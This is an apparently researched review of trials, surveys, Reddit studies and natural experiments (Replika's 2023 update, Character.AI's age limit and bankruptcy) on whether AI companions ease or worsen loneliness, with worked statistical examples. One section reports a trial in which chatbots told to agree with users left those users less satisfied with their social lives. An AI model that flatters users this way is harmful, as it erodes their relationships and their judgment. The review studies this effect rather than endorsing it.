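De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues (2026) ran five studies for *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*. In one, chatting with an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as chatting with another person, and watching YouTube videos helped less. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* reports that the other person was a stranger, and that the companion also helped more than keeping a journal or talking to a chatbot built for tasks.

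Another of the studies lasted a week, and 922 people finished it. Loneliness after the daily conversation was significantly lower than in the control condition on four of the seven days. Feeling heard explained more of the reduction in loneliness than the chatbot's performance did. People also underestimated how much the companion helped, so some lonely people may be avoiding a product that would make them feel better for a while.

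Participants rated their loneliness right after each conversation, and relief at that moment may leave almost no trace in a survey that asks about loneliness in general. Suppose a conversation lowers someone's loneliness by 0.3 SD for two of their 16 waking hours. Averaged over the day, the effect is

0.3 × 2/16 = 0.0375 SD.

A trial would need about 11,150 people in each group to detect an effect that small. The short studies' finding of a benefit and the longer studies' null result could therefore both be correct.

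### Two to four weeks

*Is a Random Human Peer Better than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial of 296 new students described earlier. Over two weeks, loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a fellow student every day. It fell by about 2% both among those who texted a chatbot and among those who wrote one sentence a day in a journal, according to The Star's *Lonely?* (2026).

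The human partners had an advantage over the chatbot because they had met the participants briefly in person before the texting began. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* also points out that it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. A student can also run into a classmate on campus, which may matter more than the texts.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 people to use a companion chatbot or do a control task for 21 days, and found no overall effect. Both trials had just under 100 people in each group, so the smallest effect each could reliably detect was about 0.4 SD, before adjusting for starting scores. That is more than six times the improvement people got from leaving Facebook for six weeks, so neither trial can rule out a modest benefit or harm.

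Kirk and colleagues ran a month-long trial at the UK AI Security Institute with 2,028 British adults, enough to detect smaller effects. The warmer versions of the chatbot changed emotional health by 0.00 SD (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) and social health by +0.04 SD (−0.02 to 0.10) compared with the colder versions. Any effect of warmth on wellbeing over a month is therefore probably small.

The topic of conversation mattered slightly more. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned half the participants to discuss their emotional lives and the other half to debate British policy. After a month, emotional health was 0.06 SD lower (0.01 to 0.11) in the first group. To find out whether the personal conversations did harm or the policy debates did good, the researchers compared both groups with people in their separate trial who talked to the chatbot only once. People who debated policy were 0.09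 SD better off than the single-conversation group, and people who discussed their feelings were about the same. This suggests that those who discussed their feelings missed a benefit more than they were directly harmed, but the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two trials. The interval given for the 0.09, from 0.08 to 0.25, is also not centred on it, so one of those numbers may be a misprint.

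Fang and colleagues (2025) had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly varied whether people typed or spoke, how expressive the chatbot's voice was, and whether the topics were personal. These assigned conditions made no significant difference. People who used the chatbot more became lonelier and socialised less, but they chose how long to use it, so this finding has the same selection problem as any survey. The contrast between topics may also have been weak, since MIT Media Lab's *Supportive?* reports that only a small group had emotional or personal conversations.

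Chatbots could also change how people feel about their friends without changing how often they see them. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 American adults either to discuss personal dilemmas with different kinds of AI over three weeks or to a group without AI. People whose chatbot agreed with them were less satisfied with their social lives than people whose chatbot stayed neutral (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.20 SD). They spent as much time with others as before, and their mood was no different.

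A time diary would not have shown this effect. The effect may be smaller in ordinary use, because the researchers chose topics on which agreement could be harmful, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Satisfaction was also an exploratory outcome, not one of the trial's four main outcomes.

### The French trial

The largest trial of personal conversations with AI took place in France in early 2026. Fréget and colleagues recruited adults from an online panel and asked a random half of them to talk to an AI tool of their choice at least once a day for 28 days about their experiences, feelings, goals or concerns. The other half carried on as usual. Osmonbekov reports that 12,365 people took part.

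Fréget and colleagues report that by the end of the study, the people assigned to talk to AI were lonelier and less satisfied with life than the others, felt more depressed, and ate more dinners alone. According to Osmonbekov, they also spent less time in person with friends and family.

The paper's abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size, and in a trial this large even a tiny effect can be statistically significant. With 12,365 people in two equal groups, the standard error of the difference between them is 2 ÷ √12,365 = 0.018 SD, so any difference above 1.96 × 0.018 = 0.035 SD would be significant at the 5% level. On a life-satisfaction scale with an SD of 2, that is 0.07 points, equivalent to about one person in 14 dropping by one point. Adjusting for people's starting scores would make even smaller effects significant.

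Dropout can easily distort small effects. Fréget and colleagues planned to check for this with Lee bounds, which remove the highest or lowest scorers from the group with more responses until the response rates match. Suppose 82% of the control group answered the final survey but only 78% of the AI group did. The method would then remove 4 ÷ 82, or about 5%, of the control group's answers. If scores follow a bell curve, this would move the control average by up to 0.11 SD in either direction. An estimated harm of 0.04 SD could then be anything from a benefit of 0.07 SD to a harm of 0.15 SD.

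The trial's conclusion therefore depends on the two groups dropping out at nearly the same rate. The researchers found no sign of a difference in a pilot study of 1,000 people, but a pilot of that size would usually miss a gap smaller than about seven percentage points.

The first stage, the effect of assignment on AI use, is also uncertain. Assignment raised social and emotional use substantially, but the researchers did not see the conversations and relied on people's reports, at the end, of how many days they had talked to an AI about personal matters. Suppose the AI group became 0.04 SD lonelier than the control group and reported 14 more days of conversation. Scaled up to all 28 days, the effect would be 0.04 × 28/14 = 0.08 SD. If people had exaggerated and the true difference was 7 days, it would be 0.16 SD. Exaggerated reports would therefore make each day of conversation look less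 harmful than it was, but would not change the intention-to-treat effect.

The assignment also required people to think about their personal lives every day as well as talk to an AI. Dwelling on problems could make people lonelier even if they wrote about them in a notebook. The trial's registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), lists only one extra task for the control group, which is to note the days on which they happened to have such conversations. A third group that kept a diary would have separated the effect of reflection from the effect of talking to an AI. The journal writers in the trial by Li and colleagues did not become lonelier, which is mild evidence against blaming reflection alone, but they wrote only one sentence a day.

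Despite these gaps, this is the most informative trial so far on whether personal conversations with AI help the average adult. It compared these conversations with ordinary life and was large enough that it would almost certainly have detected a benefit as small as 0.1 SD.

### Following people for a year

No trial has yet assigned people to a companion for a year, so the evidence on longer use comes from surveys and social media posts. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. They tested whether turning to AI for companionship predicted loneliness and whether loneliness predicted turning to AI. The results depended on how they measured loneliness.

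When Folk and Dunn measured emotional isolation with a single question, people who increased their social use of chatbots later became lonelier. When they used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. The broader measure is more stable, so the single question may detect short periods of loneliness that the broader one misses, or it may be noisier. Folk and Dunn urge caution because the analyses were exploratory.

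Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. More intensive use at the start did not directly predict significantly lower wellbeing at the end (−0.03), after the researchers accounted for earlier wellbeing and later use. Starting intensity also had an indirect link to wellbeing (−0.03), because intensive users tended to remain so, and intensive use at the end went with lower wellbeing. The two links total about −0.06 SD of wellbeing for each extra SD of starting intensity.

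The researchers attribute most of the link to seeing people less. In the second survey, each extra SD of chatbot intensity went with 0.17 SD less time with other people in person, and each SD of time in person went with about 0.14 SD more wellbeing. Multiplying the two gives

−0.17 × 0.14 = −0.024 SD.

But all three measurements come from the same survey. Someone who became depressed that year might have stopped seeing friends and then turned to Character.AI, and the calculation would produce the same result. With a third survey, the researchers could check whether chatbot use changed before social contact did.

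Losing 63% of the participants could also create a misleading result. Suppose that, among 100 users, a companion makes 50 people 0.2 SD happier and 50 people 0.2 SD unhappier, for an average effect of zero. If 27 of the happier ones and 10 of the unhappier ones answer the second survey, the average among the 37 who answer is

(27 × 0.2 − 10 × 0.2) ÷ 37 = +0.09 SD.

If unhappier people were more likely to answer, the bias would be in the opposite direction. In their study of changes in chatbot use, Zhang and colleagues modelled who came back. Their results suggest that those who returned were more engaged with chatbots than their first answers would predict. No model can recover the wellbeing of people who left for reasons the first survey did not measure.

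Yuan and colleagues (2026) used Reddit data rather than surveys to compare users who took up AI companions with matched users who did not. In Briefly's *AI Friends Can Make You Feel More Alone*, the researchers say companion users shared their emotions more freely but also expressed more loneliness and suicidal thoughts.

Matching can pair companion users with people whose earlier Reddit posts were similar, but it can't account for a divorce that nobody mentioned there. Posts are also an ambiguous measure of how people feel. Given the finding that users became more expressive, some may write "I'm lonely" more often without being any lonelier. Posts about suicide deserve attention either way, but their number doesn't measure how many people a companion put at risk.

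### Why the results differ

The trials used different chatbots and gave their comparison groups different things to do.

| Trial | Chatbot | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | A caring chatbot built by the researchers | A stranger, YouTube, a journal or a task assistant |
| Li and colleagues | A supportive chatbot on Discord | A fellow student or a one-sentence journal |
| Kirk and colleagues | Llama 3.1 at five levels of warmth | Other levels of warmth, or political topics |
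| Fang and colleagues | ChatGPT | Other voices and topics |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | GPT-4o, instructed to agree | A neutral or challenging version, or no AI |
| Fréget and colleagues | Any AI tool the participant liked | Life as usual |

The choice of comparison can change the conclusion even within one trial. In Li and colleagues' study, loneliness fell by 2% among students with a chatbot. That was the same change as among the journal writers, and 7 percentage points less than the drop among students with a human partner. Someone could cite the same data as evidence that chatbots help, do nothing or do harm. The right comparison for a particular person is whatever they would otherwise be doing, which for a lonely person at midnight is more likely to be watching YouTube than talking to a classmate.

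People may also get less out of a chatbot that a researcher tells them to use. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or another participant, then randomly assigned them one or the other for a five-minute text conversation. Among people who had chosen AI, those who got it felt 0.72 points more empathy from their partner than those who got a human, but AI had no significant advantage in empathy among people who had chosen a human. Another AI model rated the chatbot's replies equally empathetic in both groups, so the difference probably came from how people received them.

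A trial that assigns AI to everyone may therefore underestimate how much it helps the people who seek it out. This could explain the lack of benefit in the French trial, but it does not explain the harm well, because participants rated their conversations as pleasant.

Another possible explanation is that general assistants are worse company than chatbots designed as companions. The evidence for this is weak. The chatbot in the trial by Li and colleagues was highly supportive and still did no better than a journal. Kirk and colleagues found that a chatbot's warmth had almost no effect on wellbeing, and that giving it a memory of earlier conversations made no difference. Memory is therefore also a less likely reason for Li and colleagues' result. But no trial in the table tested a commercial companion that someone had used for months and shaped to their own taste.

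Most of the chatbots are also out of date. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their trial in early 2026 with a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, and De Freitas began with GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT. The French participants picked their own tools, so those were probably closest to what people were using in 2026.

Finally, everyone in these trials knew whether they were talking to an AI. Someone who has read that chatbots make people lonely may notice loneliness more after a month of using one, and someone who hopes for relief may report feeling better. The problem is worse when only one group has a task, as in the French trial. A count of dinners eaten alone is less open to suggestion than a mood rating, so the increase in solitary dinners makes the French result more convincing, although the dinners were also self-reported.

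### The case for benefit

Most of the longer trials recruited broadly, and many participants may have had little loneliness to relieve. Suppose a companion makes the loneliest tenth of the population 0.30 SD less lonely and everyone else 0.05 SD lonelier. The average effect is

0.1 × (−0.30) + 0.9 × 0.05 = +0.015 SD,

a slight harm, even though the people who most needed help got a lot of it.

Some studies of lonely people do point to larger benefits. PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* describes a trial with 120 severely lonely college students. One group followed a detailed plan for using Replika that included sharing their feelings with it, completing psychological assessments and getting help with their studies. The plan may have helped as much as the chatbot did, and few ordinary users would follow one.

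Osmonbekov describes a New York pilot programme that gave nearly 1,000 older adults a chatbot and reported a decline in loneliness. A decline alone is weak evidence, since people often join such programmes at a low point and would have recovered somewhat anyway. A six-week trial of a companion designed for wellness is more persuasive because it had a comparison group. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* reports that the companion improved college students' emotional and general wellbeing relative to students who did not get the app.

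The French data could show whether lonely people benefit, since the loneliest tenth of the participants would be about 1,240 people, enough to detect an effect of 0.16 SD. Fréget and colleagues planned to compare people above and below the middle of the loneliness scale, but this would dilute a benefit confined to the loneliest few. Ibrahim and colleagues found that a chatbot's agreeableness affected people with weak and strong social networks about equally on their main outcomes. This is weak evidence against the idea that lonely people respond very differently, though the trial compared kinds of AI and was not designed to find out who benefits from having one.

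There is therefore a good case that AI companions provide relief for minutes or hours. It is plausible but unproven that they provide lasting help to people who are very lonely or who use a product designed to improve their wellbeing.

### The case for harm

Evidence of harm comes from several study designs with different weaknesses. In France, having personal conversations with AI made people lonelier. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, giving up AI for two weeks made people less lonely. They also had more in-person interactions (by 0.18 SD) and felt more supported by others (by 0.10 SD), while spending about as long at work.

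A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked for ChatGPT messages sent from any device, so the researchers did not have to rely only on self-reports. Of the people in the two-week group who finished, 81% fully complied. Their emotional state and general wellbeing did not detectably change.

The reduction in loneliness is less certain than it looks. Zhao and colleagues planned the study to detect effects of 0.3 SD, three times what they found. The standard error was about 0.045 SD, so only estimates larger than about 0.09 SD would be significant. If the true effect were 0.05 SD, every significant estimate would be at least 75% too large. The uneven dropout would also make Lee bounds very wide, because removing enough people to even out the response rates could move the two-week group's average by about 0.25 SD. The researchers instead gave more weight to participants who resembled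 the dropouts. Their estimate hardly changed, but this method corrects only for differences they had measured.

This trial is also only indirect evidence about companions, because relationships and personal reflection made up 3.2% of the conversation topics the researchers collected. If giving up AI made these people less lonely, the most likely reason is that they asked other people for help with ordinary tasks, so an AI companion might do either more harm or less.

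Harm could also build up through attachment. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, 23% of participants came to like the chatbot less over the month but felt sadder when conversations ended. The researchers compare this pattern to early dependence. Emotional conversations with a warm chatbot produced about one additional case of this pattern for every 11 people. The researchers identified these cases from a few weeks of ratings, which do not amount to a diagnosis.

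A single conversation can also affect whom people want to talk to next. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, 70% of people who had talked to an AI for five minutes said they would choose an AI over a human stranger for a future emotional conversation, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a human. If people act on that preference for years, they could lose friendships, and a four-week trial would be too short to detect the loss.

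The case for harm is somewhat stronger than the case for lasting benefit among ordinary adults, mainly because of the French trial. The year-long surveys are consistent with it, but they would probably show a similar pattern if companions were harmless and lonely people used them more.

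## Shutdowns, feature removals and age limits as natural experiments

So far, companies and regulators have created natural experiments mostly by taking AI companions away from people who already had them.

### Replika's update of February 2023

On 2 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Replika's American owner, Luka, to stop processing the data of users in Italy. Replika had no age checks and gave unsuitable replies even to users who said they were minors, according to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023). Luka then removed erotic roleplay, a paid feature, for users worldwide. One customer, who had "married" his Replika in the app, found that it suddenly rebuffed him, according to Kitco's *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (2023).

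In late March, Luka let anyone who had joined before 1 February go back to the earlier version. Its chief executive said in Inquirer Technology's *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users* (2023) that only a "low single-digit percent" of them had done so after a day.

*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) attributes the removal to the Italian order. If that is right, the timing had nothing to do with the mood of users outside Italy, which makes the removal a useful natural experiment. The researchers analysed 12,793 posts made in January and February 2023 on Reddit forums about Replika.

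| Average per day | Before 3 February | From 3 February |
|---|---|---|
| All posts | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts | 23 | 141 |
| Positive posts | 24 | 60 |

The share of negative posts rose from about 25% to 38%. De Freitas and colleagues compared this change with the change over the same weeks in 2022 to account for seasonal effects, and found that the negative share rose by 12 percentage points more in 2023. The number of posts containing phrases such as "I feel alone" or "I want to die" rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of all posts.

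These figures describe posts, and the people posting may have changed. If the original 93 posts a day had stayed as negative as before, 118 of the 281 extra posts, or 42%, would have been negative. The whole increase could therefore have come from upset people who had rarely posted before, while the regulars felt the same. The newcomers' distress may have been real, but the posts don't show how common it was, because they came from only 3,784 people, about one for every 660 of Replika's 2.5 million active users.

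Some of the negativity was ordinary consumer anger. Posts containing the word "refund" rose from 3 to 321. The researchers read 100 posts that software had classed as sad and found that 65 explicitly expressed sadness and 40 linked it to losing a Replika.

Luka removed erotic roleplay worldwide, which also left no unaffected users to compare with. Free users never had the feature, but some of them also complained that their Replika's personality had changed. If Luka had removed the feature only in Italy, researchers could have isolated its effect by comparing Italians with other users. If the removal caused the distress, posts should have become less negative after the restoration in March, but the data end in February.

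The joining date of 1 February is probably a less useful dividing line than it looks. Someone who joined on 31 January could get erotic roleplay back and someone who joined two days later could not, but the first person had used the feature for only about three days before losing it. If 3% of such people switched back and each felt 0.2 SD better, their group's average would improve by just 0.006 SD.

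De Freitas and colleagues also ran experiments in which users imagined an update to their companion. Among 320 users, expected mourning averaged 51 on a 100-point scale if the companion became cold, compared with 8 if nothing changed. When users could return to the old version, the average for a cold companion fell to 39. Even an improvement could upset people. In another experiment, with 302 users, expected mourning was 40 if the companion became able to love hundreds of other users at once, compared with 14 if it stayed the same.

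Random assignment makes these comparisons fair, but participants were predicting how they would feel. People in the week-long study described earlier misjudged how much a companion would help them, so people may also misjudge how much they would miss one.

### Thirty disruptions on 19 platforms

The 30 changes that Do and colleagues studied took place between February 2023 and May 2026. Eleven withdrew a whole service, a character or a model, and seven limited how much people could chat or how much of their history they could keep. Safety or regulation was a reason for 15 of the changes, and commercial or organisational problems were a reason for 11.

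OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o in August 2025, one of the best-known cases, is a flawed natural experiment because OpenAI released GPT-5 at the same time. Any change in how users felt combines the effect of losing GPT-4o with their reaction to GPT-5.

Only 19 of the 30 events had a clear date and enough activity on Reddit for the interrupted time series. Do and colleagues collected 7.1 million posts and comments for these events, from 90 days before each event to 14 days after. Software classified each post and comment for signs of distress. The researchers used forums about films, mental health and Amazon's voice assistant Alexa as controls. The table gives the immediate change after an average event.

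| Type of expression | Change in odds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | +10.1% | +0.3% to +20.6% |
| Suicidal expression | +11.5% | −1.2% to +25.3% |
| Stress | +5.8% | +0.2% to +11.9% |

If only 20 posts in 1,000 express something, a 10% rise in the odds brings that to about 22. The emotional intensity of grief-related language also rose, by 0.23 standard deviations, though the interval again includes zero. Loneliness and depression showed no clear average increase, but they rose more when the company offered no help with the change, such as a way to export conversations. After those events, the odds that a post expressed loneliness rose by 49% more than after other events, with a wide interval of 7% to 108%.

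The software's errors make the rise in suicidal expression especially hard to interpret. In earlier tests it was about 90% accurate. If 1% of posts really express suicidal thoughts, and the software classifies 90% of posts of each kind correctly, it would correctly flag 0.9% of all posts and wrongly flag 9.9%. Eleven out of 12 flagged posts would then be false alarms. If the true share doubled to 2%, the odds of a flag would rise by only about 8%. An increase of 11.5% could therefore reflect a much larger rise in suicidal expression, or it could come entirely from posts in which users mourn a companion in language the software misclassifies as suicidal.

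Do and colleagues also included a change only if there was evidence that users had reacted badly, except when people lost access to a companion completely. The evidence requirement applied to nearly two-thirds of the list. Suppose companies make 20 updates, of which 10 raise distress by 10% and 10 lower it by 10%. The average effect is zero, but if only the updates that raise distress attract complaints, the list will contain just those 10 and show an average increase of 10%.

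Do and colleagues acknowledge that their list may overrepresent controversial changes. One of their main findings is that suicidal expression rose more after events that removed or restricted something central to the relationship than after milder ones, by 46% in the odds. Complete shutdowns did not have to provoke complaints to be listed, but all the milder events did. Typical mild updates are probably less upsetting than the ones in the study, so the real gap may be larger.

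### Losing a companion and never having one

Even a perfect study of these events would measure the effect of losing a companion rather than of having one. Losing a companion can hurt users even if having it did them no good, much as quitting cigarettes makes smokers irritable.

Suppose people who have never used a companion have an average wellbeing of zero. Using one lowers it by 0.05 SD, and losing one lowers it to −0.30 SD for four weeks, after which it returns to zero. A study of the first two weeks would find that removal changed wellbeing by

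−0.30 − (−0.05) = −0.25 SD.

If companions instead raised wellbeing by 0.05 SD, the same study would find a change of −0.35 SD. Removal lowers wellbeing in both cases, so we can't infer from the drop whether having a companion had made people better off.

The length of the study also matters. In the harmful version of the example, removal harms users by 0.25 SD a week for four weeks, then benefits them by 0.05 SD a week, so the total benefit equals the total harm after another 20 weeks. Do and colleagues followed posts for only 14 days, which is long enough for a company planning support for the first two weeks but not for a legislature considering a permanent ban.

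The people who write these posts are also unusually attached. De Freitas and colleagues surveyed 101 users recruited from Replika forums and found that they felt closer to their Replika than to a close friend, though less close than to a close relative. By contrast, in the trial by Zhao and colleagues, the people who became less lonely without AI had mostly used it for practical tasks.

How a relationship ends probably matters too. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, studied posts about endings in five Reddit forums. People who ended the relationship themselves showed a greater sense of closure, though they had chosen a moment when they felt ready. People who thought a change was reversible often got stuck trying to fix their companion. That seems to contradict the experiment in which an option to go back reduced mourning. The results may differ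 because participants in the experiment were promised a way back that worked, while the Reddit users could only hope for one.

### Character.AI's age limit and sale

An age limit leaves people just above it unaffected, which gives researchers a comparison group. Character.AI ended open-ended chat for under-18s on 25 November 2025, after first limiting them to two hours a day and gradually reducing that allowance, according to Fortune (2025). Teenagers could still make videos and stories with the characters. They could also reread their old chats, according to EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*.

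Enforcement was uneven. Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, warned that users entered their own date of birth and could easily give a false one. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of how young people use Character.AI, cites anecdotal evidence that young people still gained access. The company promised a new age-checking system, which EMARKETER says would initially estimate age from the type of character a user chose to chat with.

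Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It kept the service running but warned in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it would close the platform if no suitable buyer appeared. In December it chose a bid of more than $32 million from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, which plans to keep the platform open. The buyer will not receive under-18s' accounts or data, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The sale still needs court approval, and a hearing is scheduled for 7 and 8 December.

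The sale could therefore cost teenagers the records of their conversations, after the age limit had already ended the conversations themselves. Adults who stay will keep their characters and histories. But users have known since October that the service might close, and some may already have left or moved to another app. A study of the age limit would be easier to interpret if it ended before the bankruptcy.

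### What companion laws add

State laws provide further dates for natural experiments. California enacted SB 243, its companion chatbot law, in October 2025, according to AI CERTs, and it took effect in January 2026. State laws such as the reminder rules in New York and Washington mostly change how a companion behaves, so researchers would learn little about a ban from their effects.

Comparing states also works only if companies treat them differently. Suppose California requires a warning that reduces use by 5%, and a company shows it nationwide because that is simpler. Use falls by 5% in both California and Nevada, so difference-in-differences gives zero even though the warning worked. Luka's response to the Italian order shows how easily this can happen. The California law also took effect only weeks after Character.AI's national limit, so a before-and-after comparison of Californian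 teenagers would mix the effects of the two.

A national ban for minors, such as the GUARD Act, would leave no state unaffected, so researchers would have to rely on comparisons by age.

### People just under and just over 18

Someone a month short of their 18th birthday is much like someone a month past it, but only the older one may chat freely on Character.AI. Economists call a comparison across such a cutoff a regression discontinuity. Researchers plot loneliness against exact age, fit a line on each side of 18, and measure the gap between the lines at the 18th birthday. The lines account for gradual changes in loneliness with age.

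Suppose researchers recruit people within six months of 18 who used Character.AI before the limit, with the following results.

| | Just under 18 | Just over 18 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chats on Character.AI | 30% | 80% | 50 points |
| Chats on any companion | 60% | 85% | 25 points |
| Average loneliness score | 34.0 | 33.5 | −0.5 points |

The first stage is 50 points rather than 100 because some 17-year-olds give a false age and some 18-year-olds have lost interest. It falls to 25 points when the researchers count other companions, because many of the younger group have switched apps. Dividing the difference in loneliness by 0.50 gives −1 point, the effect of chatting on Character.AI instead of whatever people would otherwise do, which for some is using another companion. Dividing it by 0.25 gives −2 points, the effect of using any companion instead of none, assuming that switching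 between companions doesn't affect loneliness.

If an age limit changes the share of people who use a product by 25 percentage points (the first stage), an effect of 0.2 SD on each person whose use changed produces an average gap of 0.05 SD between the two sides of the cutoff. A simple comparison would need about 6,270 people on each side to detect that gap reliably. Fitting a sloping line on each side doubles the standard error if ages are evenly spread, which quadruples the required sample to about 25,000 per side.

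Character.AI probably has enough users near 18 for a study of its age limit. State attorneys general say that 2.1 million of its American accounts belong to minors (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). If those accounts were spread evenly across ages 13 to 17, about 210,000 would belong to people within six months of turning 18. Recruiting 25,000 of these people would be hard without the company's help.

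Researchers can handle false ages by using people's true birth dates. A 17-year-old who claims to be 19 then stays in the younger group and only weakens the first stage, the estimated effect of the age limit on companion use. If researchers used the company's age data, that person would count as an adult. People who lie to keep a companion are probably the most attached to it, so the two groups would no longer be comparable. Guessing age from the characters people choose creates the same problem, because an 18-year-old with younger tastes could lose access.

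Other things also change at 18. Many people leave school, move away from home or join a dating app around then, and any of these could affect loneliness. Not all of them happen on the birthday itself, but those that do would show up in the gap. Researchers can subtract the gap that existed before Character.AI introduced its limit. If loneliness already fell by 0.3 points at 18 in 2024, the estimate above becomes

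(−0.5 − (−0.3)) ÷ 0.25 = −0.8 points.

This correction requires an earlier survey with exact birth dates, and it doubles the required sample again if the two surveys are equally precise. It also fails if something else that happens at 18 changed between the surveys. Meta, for example, has also restricted minors' use of its AI characters. Its rules and Character.AI's together might approximate a general age limit, but the result would no longer measure the effect of either company's rule alone.

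What the comparison measures also changes over time. In December 2025, people just under 18 had recently lost open-ended chat and people just over 18 had kept it, so the difference measured the effect of a recent loss. A year later, the younger group had gone without it for about a year and the older group had just regained it, so the difference measured the effect of the first weeks after getting a companion back. Neither comparison shows what would happen to a child who grew up without one. That will take years to observe, as will the effect of growing up under Australia's age rule for social media.

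No such evaluation of Character.AI's limit appears to be public. Education Next's *New Australian Law Restricts Social Media for Kids. Is It Working?* describes a Stanford study of the Australian rule that measured whether children still had accounts before looking for changes in mental health. A study of companions could begin the same way, but researchers would also need records of use on other apps.

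The sale makes collecting those records more urgent. Character.AI expects to complete the sale around 31 December 2026, and the new owner will not have the data showing how much under-18s chatted before the limit. Users can still download their own data, so researchers could ask teenagers, with their parents' consent, to save and share their records before then.

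## Making a forecast from past media and early trials

Lawmakers will probably vote on AI companions before anyone can study children who grew up without them. Until such studies are possible, estimates of the effect of using them for several years have to come from trials that lasted about four weeks and from research on other media.

### What can carry over

A forecaster could borrow four things from earlier media. They are listed here from the weakest assumption to the strongest.

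- **How wrong early estimates tend to be.** This carries over if each new medium surprises researchers about as much as the last.
- **A mechanism, such as displacement.** It must work in the same way with the new product.
- **The sign of an effect.** The helpful and harmful mechanisms must also have a similar balance.
- **The size of an effect.** Each mechanism must be about as strong as before, among similar people.

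Statisticians call the conditions for moving an effect from one population to another transportability. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, imagine a trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to apply to New York, where people are older. If each age group responds in the same way in both cities, the effect in New York is

the sum, over age groups, of (effect in Los Angeles × share of New Yorkers in that group).

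The same formula can move a result from the average adult to the people who actually use companions. Hoibian (2026), in *L’IA émotionnelle, un ami qui vous veut du bien ?*, reports a French survey in which 11% of people aged 15 and over used AI as a psychological support, friend or romantic partner. Of these users, 40% often or always felt lonely, compared with 18% of everyone else, which makes about 20% of the whole population. Suppose a companion makes lonely people 0.05 SD less lonely and others 0.05 SD lonelier. A trial on a representative sample would find an average effect of

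0.20 × (−0.05) + 0.80 × 0.05 = +0.03 SD,

while the average among people like the current users would be 0.40 × (−0.05) + 0.60 × 0.05 = +0.01 SD.

This reweighting can fail if the groups are defined by a stand-in for what matters. In another of Pearl and Bareinboim's examples, researchers know people's language skills but not their ages. New Yorkers with a given level of skill may be older than their counterparts in Los Angeles, and so respond differently. Loneliness may be a similar stand-in. Hoibian found that users of emotional AI saw friends and family in person more often than average, so a lonely user may have little in common with a lonely person who sees nobody. The simple formula also does not allow for the possibility that the AI made some users lonely.

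Applying an effect estimated for one medium to another is harder than applying it to another city, because the product changes as well as the people. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019) warns that applying an estimate elsewhere unchanged is likely to fail in many empirical settings. Pearl and Bareinboim describe an extreme case in which two populations share no mechanism, so a study of one provides no information about the other.

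### Choosing a reference class

Forecasters of building projects can use a less demanding method called reference class forecasting, which predicts how a project will turn out from how comparable projects turned out. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, calls this the outside view. The inside view starts from the details of the project itself and tends to be too optimistic.

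Deciding what counts as comparable is difficult. According to Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, whose work inspired the method, advised choosing several reference classes and thinking harder if they lead to different forecasts.

The earlier media that might serve as precedents for AI companions had effects in different directions. With positive numbers meaning harm, the estimates are +0.06 SD for Facebook and +0.04 for Instagram in the 2020 experiment, +0.085 for Facebook's arrival at colleges, −0.18 for winning a Switch and −0.08 for winning a PS5. Their average is about −0.015 and their standard deviation is 0.11. A forecaster who knew nothing else might therefore predict a new medium's effect with a distribution centred on 0 with an SD of 0.10.

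That summary is rough because it treats the benefit of leaving Facebook as equal to the harm of having it, and it mixes depression, distress and general mood. Adding the trial that blocked mobile internet, which had an effect of about a third of a standard deviation, would move the centre to +0.04 and widen the SD to 0.17. Five or six estimates are also very few for this method. Even for large construction projects, Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues find in *Reference class forecasting* that questions remain about when the method is valid.

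### How companions differ from earlier media

Kahneman's advice to think harder means asking which differences matter and which way each one should move the forecast.

| Feature | Earlier media | AI companions | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it displaces | Mostly other media and evenings out | Possibly conversation with people | More loneliness |
| Whether it answers back | Only if another person does | Always | Less loneliness at first, unclear later |
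| Whether friends' use matters | Greatly, for social media | Little, for the user | Less harm than social media |
| How fast it changes | Usually over years | Within months, or overnight | A wider range both ways |
| Who adopts first | Varies | Younger and lonelier people | Later users may benefit less |

The evidence on whether AI displaces human contact comes mainly from people who gave up AI assistants for two weeks. When Zhao and colleagues asked them how their social lives had changed, 18.8% of the answers described seeking more contact with others, 7.7% mentioned asking people for things they would otherwise have asked an AI, and 42.3% reported little or no change. Any displacement matters most for people who have someone else to talk to.

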